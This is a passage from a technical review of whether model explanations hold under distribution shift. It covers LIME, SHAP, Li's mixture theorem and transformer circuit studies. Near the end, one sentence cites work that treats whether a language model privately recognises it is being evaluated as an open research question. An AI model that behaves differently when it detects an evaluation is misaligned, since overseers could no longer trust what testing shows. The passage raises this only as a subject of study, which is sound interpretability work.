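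An explanation that agrees with the model on the training distribution could be anywhere from entirely right to entirely wrong about inputs that could not have occurred in training. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* therefore adds a separate term, the share of new inputs that are of this kind multiplied by the worst possible error on them. If close-ups are 40% of later photographs, this term allows up to 40 percentage points of disagreement. Pagnoni and colleagues point out that learning itself can be impossible when training and later inputs do not overlap.

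### The mixture theorem

The bounds above limit the damage that a shift can do. A theorem by Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, gives a minimum for the damage that a suitably chosen shift will do. It compares the predictions that follow from an explanation with those of a "ground-truth model", and scores both against true outcomes with a loss between 0 and B. Let h be the explanation's loss minus the ground-truth model's loss on one input. The theorem assumes two things:

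- Over the whole training distribution P, the average losses differ by at most a small amount ε₀.
- On some region A, the explanation is systematically wrong, so that the average of h there is at least δ, which is greater than zero.

Now build a new distribution that draws a share λ of its inputs from A and the rest from P. On this mixture, the explanation's average loss exceeds the ground-truth model's by at least λδ − ε₀. The proof takes one line:

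(1 − λ) E_P[h] + λ E_P[h | A] ≥ −(1 − λ) ε₀ + λδ ≥ λδ − ε₀.

The mixture moves at most a fraction λ of the probability, so the ground-truth model's loss changes by at most λB. For example, with δ = 0.5, ε₀ = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, the explanation does worse than the ground-truth model by at least 0.04.

Li uses "fidelity" to mean closeness to the true relationships in the data, so the theorem is about whether an explanation describes the world. It applies even to the explanation in case 1, which describes the model perfectly but gives more wrong answers as mismatches become more common.

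Eshbaugh found the same gap with a network that predicted medical insurance costs. A linear surrogate had an R² of 0.92 against the network but only 0.67 against the actual costs. A linear model fitted directly to those costs reached 0.78.

The theorem does carry over to fidelity, meaning agreement with the model. If everything is scored against the learned model's outputs, h becomes the disagreement d, which is never negative. The ε₀ term then disappears, and disagreement on the mixture is at least λδ. In case 3, suppose A is the set of mismatched close-ups, where the explanation is always wrong and δ is 1. Drawing an extra 10% of photographs from A raises disagreement from 0.02% to just over 10%. Li describes shifts of this kind as modest, and this one moves only a tenth of the probability, but it makes mismatched close-ups about 500 times as common.

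### Failing somewhere and failing in use

The theorem assumes that the explanation is wrong on some region A. Li supports this with the principle that any explanation simpler than a model must differ from it on some inputs. Rao proves a version of that principle. If an explanation g matched the model f on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so f could not be more complex than g. So an explanation that is simpler than the model by more than a fixed constant must differ from it on some input. However, this guarantees a difference on only one input, which may have zero probability. If A has zero probability under P, the mixture in Li's theorem cannot be built.

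*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) proves a related "no free lunch" theorem for explanations. In a class of permitted explanations, such as all rules that use one feature, consider the one whose worst error over all inputs is smallest. Every other explanation in the class has a worst error at least that large, however well it fits the inputs around one example, so there is always another group of inputs on which it does at least that badly. If the class contains the model itself, the smallest worst error is zero, so the theorem doesn't imply that any explanation will fail.

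The background-only model is a one-feature rule, so a one-feature explanation can describe it perfectly. The explanation in case 2 fails because it is the wrong one-feature rule. Explanation methods can also fail to find a correct explanation when one exists. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* applied several methods to a linear model of life expectancy. Two gradient-based methods recovered the model's weights. LIME and a form of SHAP returned each weight multiplied by its input value, so their scores changed from one country's record to another even though the model's rule stayed the same.

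These theorems use inputs chosen to expose a weak point already found in the explanation. Actual shifts have other causes and may not produce such inputs. In case 3, if mismatches rise to 50% but close-ups stay at 1%, disagreement reaches only 0.5%. If close-ups rise to 40% but mismatches stay at 2%, it reaches 0.8%. It reaches 20% only if both changes occur, and it falls to zero if later photographs contain no mismatches.

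Li concludes that a single explanation can work only if the observed data characterise the whole population, and proposes generating a set of explanations instead. The theorem does not support a conclusion this strong, because an explanation can be wrong about many conceivable inputs and still have high fidelity in practice, as long as those inputs remain rare.

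## Do local explanations such as LIME and SHAP hold on unfamiliar inputs?

To explain a model's output for an unfamiliar input, such as a new kind of loan applicant, people can reuse a local explanation made for a different kind of applicant or run the explanation method again on the new one. The evidence differs for these two uses, and most of it depends on which inputs the method feeds to the model.

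### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which needs nothing from a model except its outputs. One of their examples is a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "atheism" and "Christianity". To explain why it put a post under "atheism", LIME takes these steps:

1. Describe the post by the words it contains.
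2. Make a few thousand altered copies, each with a random selection of words deleted.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability it gives to "atheism".
4. Give each copy the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original post and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood.
5. Pick a small number of words and fit a linear formula in those words to the recorded probabilities, with errors on heavily weighted copies costing the most.

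The explanation is the list of chosen words with their weights in the formula. For images, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words, and for tables it adds random noise to the numbers.

The newsgroup classifier got 94% of held-out posts right, but LIME gave weight to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The local explanation correctly identified a shortcut, which was a sign that the classifier would lose accuracy on posts without such headers.

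Suppose a model with one feature computes f(x) = x², and we explain its output at x = 1 with the line that has the same value and slope there, 2x − 1. At x = 1.1, the model gives 1.21 and the line gives 1.2, an error of 0.01. At x = 3, the model gives 9 and the line gives 5, an error of 4. The error grows as the square of the distance from x = 1.

LIME's explanation also depends on the size of the neighbourhood it fits. If the weighted copies spread evenly around 1 with standard deviation s, the best-fitting line is 2x − 1 + s². For s = 0.1 this is almost the line above. For s = 1 it is 2x, which gives 2 at the point it should explain, where the model gives 1. Burger found errors of this kind in the surrogates that fitted worst close to their targets. At the targets, the network's probability was about 0.5, and the surrogates missed it by 0.19 on average.

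### The inputs that LIME invents

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a model may be too irregular for any linear formula to approximate, even close to the input being explained, and suggested showing users how well the formula fits the altered copies of that input. That check covers only inputs that LIME generated. Burger therefore recommends checking separately how well the surrogate agrees with the model on inputs of the intended kind, whether the altered inputs are possible, and how much the explanation changes with how they are sampled.

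He tried all three on US census records. When he added random noise to five numerical features, 73% of the resulting records were physically impossible, mostly because they contained negative capital gains or losses. Most people have zero for both, and noise makes each zero negative half the time, so at least one is negative in 75% of their noisy copies. Noise that preserved the correlations between features did no better.

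In another test, Burger explained a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) with six features, none of them capital gains or losses. He varied only where the altered records came from, then measured how much each surrogate disagreed with the forest on the 50 nearest real records.

| Source of altered records | Share that a detector flagged as unusual | Squared disagreement with the forest | Top feature differs from first row |
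|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby real records | 4.2% | 0.0064 | – |
| A second draw of the same | 4.2% | 0.0064 | 8% |
| The same, with each feature shuffled | 4.8% | 0.0066 | 20% |
| LIME's own generator | 35.9% | 0.0172 | 90% |

Shuffling changed the most important feature in a fifth of the explanations but hardly affected agreement with the forest. Two surrogates can therefore predict the model equally well on familiar records but have different main features. LIME's own generator nearly tripled the disagreement, but it also sampled from a wider area, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the increase came from unrealistic records.

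Altering an input can also make it unlike anything the model was trained on. In *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2025) studied networks that classify graphs, such as molecules drawn as atoms and bonds. Explainers for these networks weaken a graph's links to find out which ones matter, but the networks had trained only on links that were fully present or absent. In one case, lowering the weights of some links to 0.9 and others to 0.3 made a network misclassify a graph that it had classified correctly. The researchers therefore train a substitute network on graphs with weakened links and explain that network instead. Their proof that its explanations also apply to the original network assumes that both networks are close to the best possible accuracy and that each graph has a single correct explanation.

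### Shapley values

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. The features are the team, and the model's output is what they earn. Let v(S) be the model's expected output when only the features in the set S are known. With n features, the credit for feature i is

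φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. In words, reveal the features one at a time, record how much the expected output changes when feature i appears, and average over all possible orders. The credits add up to the difference between the model's output on this input and its average output.

A model needs a value for every feature, so computing v(S) means filling in the unknown ones. One way, independent replacement ("interventional" in the literature), is to draw their values from the data without regard to the known features. The other, conditioning, is to draw them only from cases that match the known features.

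Suppose the model is f = x₁, so it doesn't use x₂. In the data, the two features are always equal and average 0. The input to explain has x₁ = x₂ = 1.

| Known features | v with independent replacement | v with conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The methods differ only when x₂ alone is known. Independent replacement then sets x₁ to its average, 0, whereas under conditioning x₁ must be 1. Two features can be added in two orders, so the credit for x₂ is the average of v(x₂) − v(none) and v(both) − v(x₁). This is (0 + 0)/2 = 0 with independent replacement and (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 with conditioning, so the credits for (x₁, x₂) are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) respectively.

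Both methods have drawbacks. Independent replacement runs the model on inputs that never occur, such as x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1, while conditioning attributes part of the prediction to a feature that the model does not use.

### The dispute over missing features

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend independent replacement. They argue that a model's inputs cause its output, and that setting one input by hand leaves the others unchanged, however strongly the features correlate in the world. They use a case much like the one above to show that conditioning can credit an irrelevant feature. When they compared the methods on linear models, independent replacement came closer to the right answer, but they defined the right answer as each feature's weight times its distance from average, which is exactly what independent replacement computes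 for a linear model.

By contrast, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warn that treating features as independent can give very wrong explanations even of a linear model. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, argue that training never constrained a network's behaviour on unrealistic inputs, so its outputs there may be meaningless. They tested this with 10,000 synthetic records of 20 features each. In a normal record, all 20 features were noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the 1% that were outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value, so those five should receive the most credit when a model classifies a record as an outlier.

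The detector found every outlier. With independent replacement, a quarter of the explanations ranked the wrong features highest at the lowest noise level, and two-thirds did at the highest. Mixing values from different records had created new outliers, which distorted the credit assigned to features. Conditioning led to far fewer errors. However, the test favours one of the two methods, since its right answer comes from how the researchers generated the outliers rather than from how the detector works.

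In another experiment, Frye and colleagues trained 1,024 models to predict whether a person had taken LSD, one for each subset of ten other drugs. The average gain in accuracy from adding a drug matched the credit it received under conditioning in a single model that used all ten. Conditioning thus indicates how well a feature predicts the outcome in the data, at least when the model is good.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, conclude that the choice depends on the purpose. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what the bank's model used. The researchers trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by their estimated contribution to the prediction, and reset the top ones to their average values. The predicted risk fell much further when the ranking came from independent replacement.

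A biologist looking for disease genes wants to learn about the disease, not one particular model. For this case, the researchers simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a linear model that kept only a few genes from each correlated group. Conditioning recovered more of the 40 genes than independent replacement did. Conditioning was unnecessary when they used a fitting method that spreads weight across correlated genes, because the model itself then spread the credit. The first model's explanation was accurate about the model, but it was a poorer guide to the disease because the model used only a few genes from each group.

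The choice also matters under distribution shift. Suppose x₁ and x₂ stop moving together, and the model f = x₁ receives x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1. It outputs 1. Someone who used the credits (0.5, 0.5) as weights would expect 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, while someone who used (1, 0) would correctly expect 1. If the two features become independent, conditioning on the new data also gives (1, 0) for the original input. The credits have then changed although the model has not, which complicates monitoring attributions for drift.

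The model f = 11x₁ − 10x₂ has the same outputs as f = x₁ as long as x₁ = x₂, and conditioning gives it the same credits, (0.5, 0.5). Independent replacement gives (11, −10). These credits correctly imply that the model will return 21 for x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1, although they look absurd beside the original data. Running a model on inputs that never occurred in training is therefore useful if such inputs may occur later. This inference works because the model is linear. In a neural network, an average over many kinds of unrealistic input may reveal little about the particular kind that appears after a shift.

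As a compromise, *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes limiting independent replacement to realistic inputs. This avoids meaningless outputs but ignores how the model behaves once correlations break. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still bases the choice on purpose, with independent replacement for debugging a model and conditioning for measuring predictive importance in the observed data. How clear an explanation seems doesn't show which method to use. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest rating for clarity to a variant that draws every missing feature separately, which makes the inputs even less realistic. Developers can also build models that mislead both LIME and SHAP.

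### What one explanation rules out

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) ask what a person can deduce about a model from the explanation of one prediction. They begin with every function the model could be, given what the person already knows. The prediction at an input x₀ rules out the functions that give a different output there, and the explanation then rules out those that would have received a different explanation. They call the explanation informative if this last step rules out some pattern of predictions on a random sample of other inputs.

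One of their theorems shows that the gradient at x₀, which is the slope of the output with respect to each feature, is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function. The proof takes a function with any predictions on the sample and bends it around x₀, in a region too small to contain a sampled input, until it has the required gradient. The gradient becomes informative if the person knows limits on how steep the function is and how fast its slope can change. If the slope changes by at most β per unit of distance, the straight-line prediction errs by at most β/2 times the squared distance from x₀. For x², β is 2, so the limit is the squared distance, which equals the actual error of 0.01 at 1.1 and 4 at 3.

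The results for SHAP with independent replacement are similar. Its credits are uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth but informative about trees with a known depth limit. They can also be uninformative about much simpler functions if two features are always equal in the data. One can then obtain the required credits by changing the function only where the features differ, which leaves every prediction on the data unchanged.

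These theorems concern what a person can deduce with certainty, and ordinary training may seldom produce functions that bend in the ways the proofs require. Still, the theorems count against blaming failed explanations on the simplicity of models, because knowing that a model is simple makes its explanations informative. A model can use few features without being simple in this sense.

### Tests on shifted data

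In an experiment on California house prices, Eshbaugh applied a surrogate explanation of a network to the lowest and highest incomes without refitting it. The surrogate fitted the network much worse than before for the poorest homes, but as well as before for the richest. Both groups lay outside the training range, so unfamiliarity did not by itself determine how much the fit worsened. The test has little bearing on LIME, which would fit a new formula to each home.

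Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?*, trained networks to recognise animals in about 11,000 photographs from automatic cameras at four locations, leaving out one location at a time for testing. They made a separate heatmap of pixel importance for each photograph, including those from new locations. They then started from a blurred image and restored its pixels, most important first. If the heatmap is faithful, the network's score for the correct animal should rise early, giving a larger area under the score curve. That area averaged 0.778 at familiar locations and 0.584 at new ones.

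This drop is weaker evidence of lost fidelity than it appears. The networks identified only 46% of the animals correctly at the new locations, and a network that does not recognise an animal may give it a low score whichever pixels are restored first. Li and colleagues also treat a heatmap that highlights branches as unreliable, but if the network used the branches, the heatmap is faithful and the problem is in the network. In a second test, on urban land use, they compared attributions with those of models that experts had verified. Agreement fell from 0.535 to −0.113 in new regions, but this score measures how well the explanations match scientific knowledge rather than the model.

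They then trained networks to produce consistent heatmaps across locations. At new locations, this raised the fidelity score from 0.584 to 0.644 and accuracy from 46% to 53%. But the training included a penalty that favours heatmaps with fewer highlighted pixels, so the improvement isn't evidence that using more features would help.

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, added the comparison that Li and colleagues lacked. They trained language models to predict whether reviews were favourable, using six datasets of film, business and product reviews, and tested each model on its own dataset and two others. They then ranked the words of each review by importance using five attribution methods, which did not include LIME or SHAP. They scored the rankings on sufficiency, which is high if the model keeps its prediction when given only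 the top-ranked words, and comprehensiveness, which is high if the prediction weakens when those words are removed.

The researchers expected both scores to fall on unfamiliar reviews, but in many cases the scores rose. The scores of words chosen at random also rose. The comprehensiveness scores of a model trained on Yelp reviews illustrate the problem. DeepLift is one of the attribution methods, and SST and IMDB are datasets of film reviews.

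| Ranking of words | Yelp (familiar) | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLift | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Random | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Difference | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

DeepLift was no better at finding important words in unfamiliar reviews. The model's predictions had become easier to change by deleting any words, important or not. Chrysostomou and Aletras therefore recommend judging an attribution method by how far it outperforms choosing words at random. In their results, the best method, which combines the model's attention weights with gradients, increased its lead over random choice in six of the twelve pairings of a model with an unfamiliar dataset. Its lead shrank in five and stayed the same in one. The counts were the same for sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The models classified less accurately in all twelve pairings, but fidelity did not consistently fall.

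The study also covers classifiers with built-in explanations, in which one part selects words from the review and another classifies the review from those words alone. One such design did about as well as a comparable classifier that used the whole text in nine of the twelve unfamiliar pairings. After training on IMDB, it selected only 1.9% of the words in IMDB reviews and 3.1% of those in Yelp reviews. Even in an unfamiliar review, the selected words are the second part's entire input, though they do not show why the first part chose them or how the second part combined them.

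## Do explanations of a transformer predict what it does on new kinds of input?

Unlike LIME and SHAP, some explanations describe the calculation inside a network. Because the network's weights are the same for every input, these explanations might also hold for every input. Researchers have tested this on transformers, the kind of network used in today's language models.

### Attention and bracket matching

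A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, which can be words, characters or brackets. It moves information between positions through components called attention heads. For each position, a head computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The weight that position i gives to position j depends on how well the query of i matches the key of j:

wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ)

The head's output at position i is the weighted average of the values, using these weights. For example, if three positions score 3, 1 and 0, they get weights of about 84%, 11% and 4%. People often explain a head by describing which positions get the most weight.

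Bracket matching is a convenient test because its solution is known. After "( [ ]", the only closing bracket that can come next is ")", since the square pair is already complete. A model can find this by tracking the nesting depth, which is the number of brackets opened so far minus the number closed. The depths after these three brackets are 1, 2 and 1. The bracket to close is the most recent opening bracket whose depth equals the current depth, in this case "(".

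Two attention layers are enough to match brackets. In a solution researchers wrote by hand, the first head gives every position equal weight, with a value of +1 for opening brackets and −1 for closing ones. Its output is the depth divided by the number of brackets so far, which is 1/3 here. The network turns this into a vector representing the depth, and the second head uses these vectors as queries and keys to find the matching bracket.

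### Running a simplified copy

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 bracket sequences with 20 types of bracket and a maximum depth of 10. The trained models resembled the hand-written solution. The first head spread its attention widely, and the second gave most weight to the latest unmatched opening bracket.

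The researchers then simplified the second head in three ways:

- They found the directions that account for most of the variation in its keys and queries on 1,000 training sequences, and kept only the first few of the 32.
- They sorted the keys and queries into clusters and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster.
- They gave all the attention to the highest-scoring position, which is called one-hot attention.

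People often study an attention head through simplifications like the first two, for instance by plotting its keys on a few axes. To measure fidelity directly, Friedman and colleagues ran the simplified network on new inputs and counted how often it predicted the same closing bracket as the original.

The simplified model with four dimensions agreed with the original model nearly 100% of the time on sequences whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training with different bracket types. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. On sequences nested more deeply than any in training, the original got about 75% of brackets right. A simplified model with eight dimensions made similar errors overall but did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded.

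Long sequences with new bracket patterns are in-distribution in practice, so the result for them needs a different interpretation from the one Friedman and colleagues give. Sixteen pairs of brackets can form more than 35 million patterns, so a long sequence almost never repeats a pattern from training. When the researchers drew fresh sequences in the same way as the training data, nearly all had new patterns, and the results matched those for long sequences with new patterns. The "familiar" test set contained only short sequences, of at most 30 brackets, and made the simplification look better than it was on ordinary inputs. The deeper sequences do involve a distribution shift.

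One-hot attention agreed closely with the model on both old and new patterns but not at new depths, where it was slightly more accurate. At those depths, the model sometimes gave the right bracket the most weight but still answered wrongly because it gave too much weight to others. One-hot attention removes those other weights, so anyone relying on it would expect fewer errors than the model makes. The simplification uses no training data, so a narrow sample cannot explain the mismatch.

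### The copying head in models of code

Friedman and colleagues repeated the test with four-layer transformers that predict the next character of computer code. They trained the models on about 200,000 Java functions with brackets nested at most three deep, then tested them on Java functions with deeper nesting and on functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go. They simplified one attention head at a time and counted only characters that the original model predicted correctly.

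Agreement was consistently higher for Java than for the unfamiliar languages. The difference was largest for closing brackets and repeated words, such as a variable name used earlier in the function. It was smaller for spaces and Java's reserved words, which a model can often predict from the characters just before them.

One head accounted for much of the problem with repeated words. It appeared to be part of an induction head, a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. If a function contains "totalPrice" and the model has just produced "tota", the mechanism raises the probability of "l". When the researchers reduced this head's keys and queries from 64 dimensions to 16, the simplified model's agreement with the original on repeated words fell to 75% even in Java, and to as low as 61% in the unfamiliar languages.

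Deeper nesting in Java made no visible difference to overall agreement. Friedman and colleagues suggest that in code written by people, the surrounding text helps predict which bracket comes next, so a model depends less on exact matching. Agreement on closing brackets alone was lower in deeper functions, but closing brackets are a small share of all characters, so the drop did not show in the overall average.

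Another test used models that translate instructions such as "turn thrice" into a series of commands. Agreement did not fall for new combinations with the verb "jump", which appeared in the training data only as an isolated word, but it fell slightly for sequences longer than those in training.

### Strong and weak features

Friedman and colleagues suggest that simplification keeps the features a model represents most strongly and drops weaker ones it needs on new inputs. Suppose each key has two numbers, the first either 10 or −10 and the second either 1 or −1. The first accounts for about 99% of the variance, so a one-dimensional summary keeps it and discards the second. If the first number is enough to identify the right bracket in familiar sequences, the summary always matches the model on them. In a new sequence, two candidate brackets may share the same first number, and the model then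 distinguishes them by the second, which the summary lacks.

The errors in the bracket models fit this account. An opening bracket is always an odd number of positions from its partner, because everything between them comes in pairs. The models strongly represented whether a depth was odd or even. On new patterns, the simplified versions tended to choose a position that was off by an even number of places. They had kept the odd-or-even feature but lost some of the finer information about depth.

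The trained model used more features than its simplified copy, and on new patterns and at depths 11 and 12 it was often right where the copy was wrong. This supports the rival claim that explanations fail because they leave something out. Simplicity bias may still contribute indirectly. Friedman and colleagues cite work by Lampinen and others showing that networks represent a feature more strongly if it is common in the training data or easy to compute. A network might therefore use a difficult feature but represent it so weakly that a simplified copy omits it.

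Fitting the simplification to a wider range of inputs might reduce the loss. The researchers expect including deeper sequences would help the clusters, but they did not test this. They simplified only one component at a time, and note that simplifying a whole circuit could produce larger differences.

### Forecasting which rule a model will follow

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested a much less detailed prediction. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of round brackets as valid or invalid, using data that fit two rules equally well. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many opening as closing brackets. Under the nesting rule, each closing bracket must also pair with an earlier opening bracket.

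| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | In training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | valid | valid | yes |
| ((() | invalid | invalid | yes |
|)( | valid | invalid | no |

Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On strings where the rules disagree, 66 models always followed the counting rule, and 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time. Many others fell in between. Changing only the random seed could move a model almost from one extreme to the other.

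No single rule was simplest for every network. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours simpler solutions. It pushed networks with one or three layers towards the counting rule, but those with two layers towards the nesting rule.

The researchers then tried to predict each model's rule from its attention on familiar strings. In "())(", the number of opening minus closing brackets runs 1, 0, −1, 0, so the third bracket breaks the nesting rule. They looked for heads that, at the end of a string, consistently gave such brackets more weight than all the others, or consistently gave them less. A head qualified if it did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of bracket.

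Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head gave the nesting rule's answer on more than half of the new strings, but the method missed 32% of the models that did so. Ranking models held out from the analysis by whether they had such a head gave an AUROC of 0.85.

This result is less impressive next to a simple baseline, which reached an AUROC of 0.95 using only the number of layers, the number of heads and the weight decay. When all the test models had a combination of depth and weight decay that was absent from the fitting data, the baseline fell to 0.54, close to guessing, while the attention method reached 0.73.

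In a second test, Li and colleagues used 79 larger transformers that turn English statements into questions. "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" should become "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", but a model that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front will start with "Doesn't". In the training sentences, the first auxiliary was always the main one, so moving the first auxiliary and moving the main one gave the same question. The researchers looked for attention heads that, just before the question began, put more than 20% of their attention on the main auxiliary.

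Of the 59 models with such a head, 76% mostly followed the correct rule on new sentences. Of all the models that mostly followed it, 85% had the head, which implies that about two-thirds of all 79 models did. Having the head was therefore a useful but modest sign that a model would follow the rule.

### Heads that oppose the rule they predict

Li and colleagues found that whether the heads carry out the rule, as these results seem to suggest, depends on the kind of head. They tested this by ablation, making every head in the bracket classifiers spread its attention evenly.

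Some heads always gave more weight to brackets that break the nesting rule. Models with these heads followed the rule less after ablation, so the heads seem to support it. Other heads gave more weight to such brackets only if the string's last position also broke the rule, and otherwise gave more weight to the remaining brackets. Models with these heads followed the rule more after ablation, so the heads interfered with it, even though their presence predicted rule-following as well as the first kind's did. Ablating one head at a time gave the same pattern.

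In the question-forming models, ablating the heads that attended to the main auxiliary changed the results by less than one percentage point. The suppression in the bracket models therefore doesn't occur in all transformers, but it shows that a pattern can predict a model's behaviour without causing it.

Ablating these attention heads on familiar strings also didn't reliably show how much they matter on new ones. Spreading their attention evenly reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had substantial effects on new strings. Across models, the two effects correlated at only 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that networks contain backup circuits that compensate on familiar strings but not on new ones.

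Even the description of a single attention head can become inaccurate on new strings. About 77% of the heads that tracked nesting errors on familiar strings still did so on new ones. Of the heads whose preference depended on the last position, a quarter switched to favouring a different kind of bracket from the one in their description.

Results like these are hard to obtain from a single network. Most studies of circuits examine one model, often at one point in its training, so we usually don't know whether another random seed would produce the same circuit (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026, *Position*).

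### Leftover circuits

Eighteen of the bracket classifiers followed neither rule on new strings, and instead answered "valid" if the string began with an opening bracket and "invalid" otherwise. They could not have used this rule on familiar strings, where they were at least 99% accurate, because it gives the wrong answer for half of the invalid ones.

Li and colleagues propose that the rule comes from what they call a "vestigial" (leftover) circuit. On this hypothesis, the network learns the first-bracket rule early in training, then learns to suppress it on familiar strings once it finds a better method. The circuit remains, and it determines the output on other kinds of string because the network never learned to suppress it there.

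Two observations support this. Weight decay tends to remove unneeded circuits, and all 18 models were trained without it. They also all had one layer, and they made up 60% of the models trained with that setup. Other one-layer models appeared to use the first-bracket rule on new strings for a time before settling on counting. But the researchers inferred the circuit from the models' answers and did not isolate it inside a network.

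A leftover circuit has the same effect as the omitted branch in the close-up photograph example. Suppose someone explains one of these models with the counting rule. The explanation agrees with the model on at least 98% of familiar strings, since each is right on at least 99% of them. The counting rule classifies all the new strings as valid, but the model does so only for the roughly 45% that begin with an opening bracket, so fidelity falls to about 45%.

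These models had one rule that worked on familiar strings and another that appeared only on new ones, so they did not rely on a single feature everywhere. The explanation left out the second rule. Simplicity bias could help explain why that rule existed, since networks often learn simple rules first.

### Testing whether a known mechanism is still at work

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with eight billion weights. They wanted to predict whether its answer to a new prompt would be correct. They used five tasks:

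- identify which of two names a sentence does not repeat
- judge whether a price lies within a given range
- name the country in which a city lies
- answer multiple-choice exam questions
- follow an instruction not to reveal anything about the Harry Potter books

Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model handled a new prompt in the same way as familiar ones. In the name task, a familiar prompt might be "Anna and Ben were working at the shop. Ben decided to give a pen to", to which the answer is Anna. The method then works as follows:

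1. Propose an intermediate result that the model has to compute. Here it is whether the unrepeated name came first or second.
2. Find where the model stores this result. Using familiar prompts that the model answers correctly, search for directions in its activations that control the answer. Copying the values along these directions from a "second" prompt into the prompt about Anna and Ben should change the answer to Ben.
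3. Run the model on the new prompt, and record its answer and its values along the same directions.
4. Copy those values into the model while it processes a familiar prompt, leaving the rest of its activations alone. If its answer to the new prompt was the second name, it should now give the second name in the familiar prompt too.
5. Repeat this with several familiar prompts. The more often the expected answer appears, the more likely it is that the model used the known mechanism on the new prompt, and so that its answer was correct.

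Huang and colleagues compared this with the model's confidence in its answer and with probes trained to predict from the model's activations whether the answer was correct. They tested all the methods on familiar prompts and on prompts with changes such as typing errors, Chinese names or different currency symbols.

Counterfactual simulation is often quoted as improving average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. That figure fits the results on altered prompts, where counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of ten tests. Its advantage was much smaller on familiar prompts, where it averaged 0.904 across the five tasks, against 0.883 for a probe on the last token of the prompt.

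The country task shows why counterfactual simulation did better than the model's confidence at predicting correctness. Each prompt began with two worked examples. When both examples were cities in Vietnam, the model got 89% of its answers right, and its confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.903. When both were cities in Suriname, the model got only 72% right, apparently because the examples misled it, and the AUROC for confidence fell to 0.693. The AUROC for counterfactual simulation was 0.932 with the Vietnam examples and 0.931 with the Suriname examples.

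The method needs a person to propose the mechanism, and it works less well when the proposal is vague. For the exam questions, the only shared mechanism was choosing among lettered options. When the researchers added the distracting option "The correct answer is A", the method scored 0.810 and confidence scored 0.770. For longer Harry Potter passages, confidence did better than the method.

Nobody outside Meta can check which prompts resemble Llama's training data, so Huang and colleagues defined a distribution shift as a change to the prompt that leaves the task the same. They chose changes that made the model less accurate.

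### Why the three results are compatible

The three groups required different things of their explanations.

| What researchers took from familiar inputs | What it had to predict on new inputs |
|---|---|
| A simplified attention head | Each output of the model |
| A pattern of attention | Which of two rules the model mostly follows |
| The place where the model stores an intermediate result | Whether each answer is correct |

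A simplified head has to preserve everything that affects the output, including features that hardly matter on familiar inputs. But predicting which of two rules a model follows only requires a sign that tends to accompany the rule. The sign can be reliable even if the head opposes the rule or has no effect on it. However, it can't be used to predict which strings will make the model depart from the rule.

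Counterfactual simulation uses the model's activations on a new prompt to check whether an explanation still holds there, and treats a failure as a warning that the answer may be wrong. The simplified heads came with no such check. So Huang and colleagues do not contradict Friedman and colleagues, because a mechanism can fail to apply to many new prompts and still be useful for predicting errors, if someone can tell when it fails.

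Anyone who can run a model on a new input can observe what it does without predicting it from an explanation. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tests explanations of language models by changing the models' prompts, acknowledges that this applies to its own test. It argues that such tests are valuable as practice for questions whose answers nobody can check, such as whether a model privately recognises that it is being evaluated. Success on the test is useful evidence about those questions only to the extent that they depend on factors similar to those behind the questions in the test.

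### Tests on larger models

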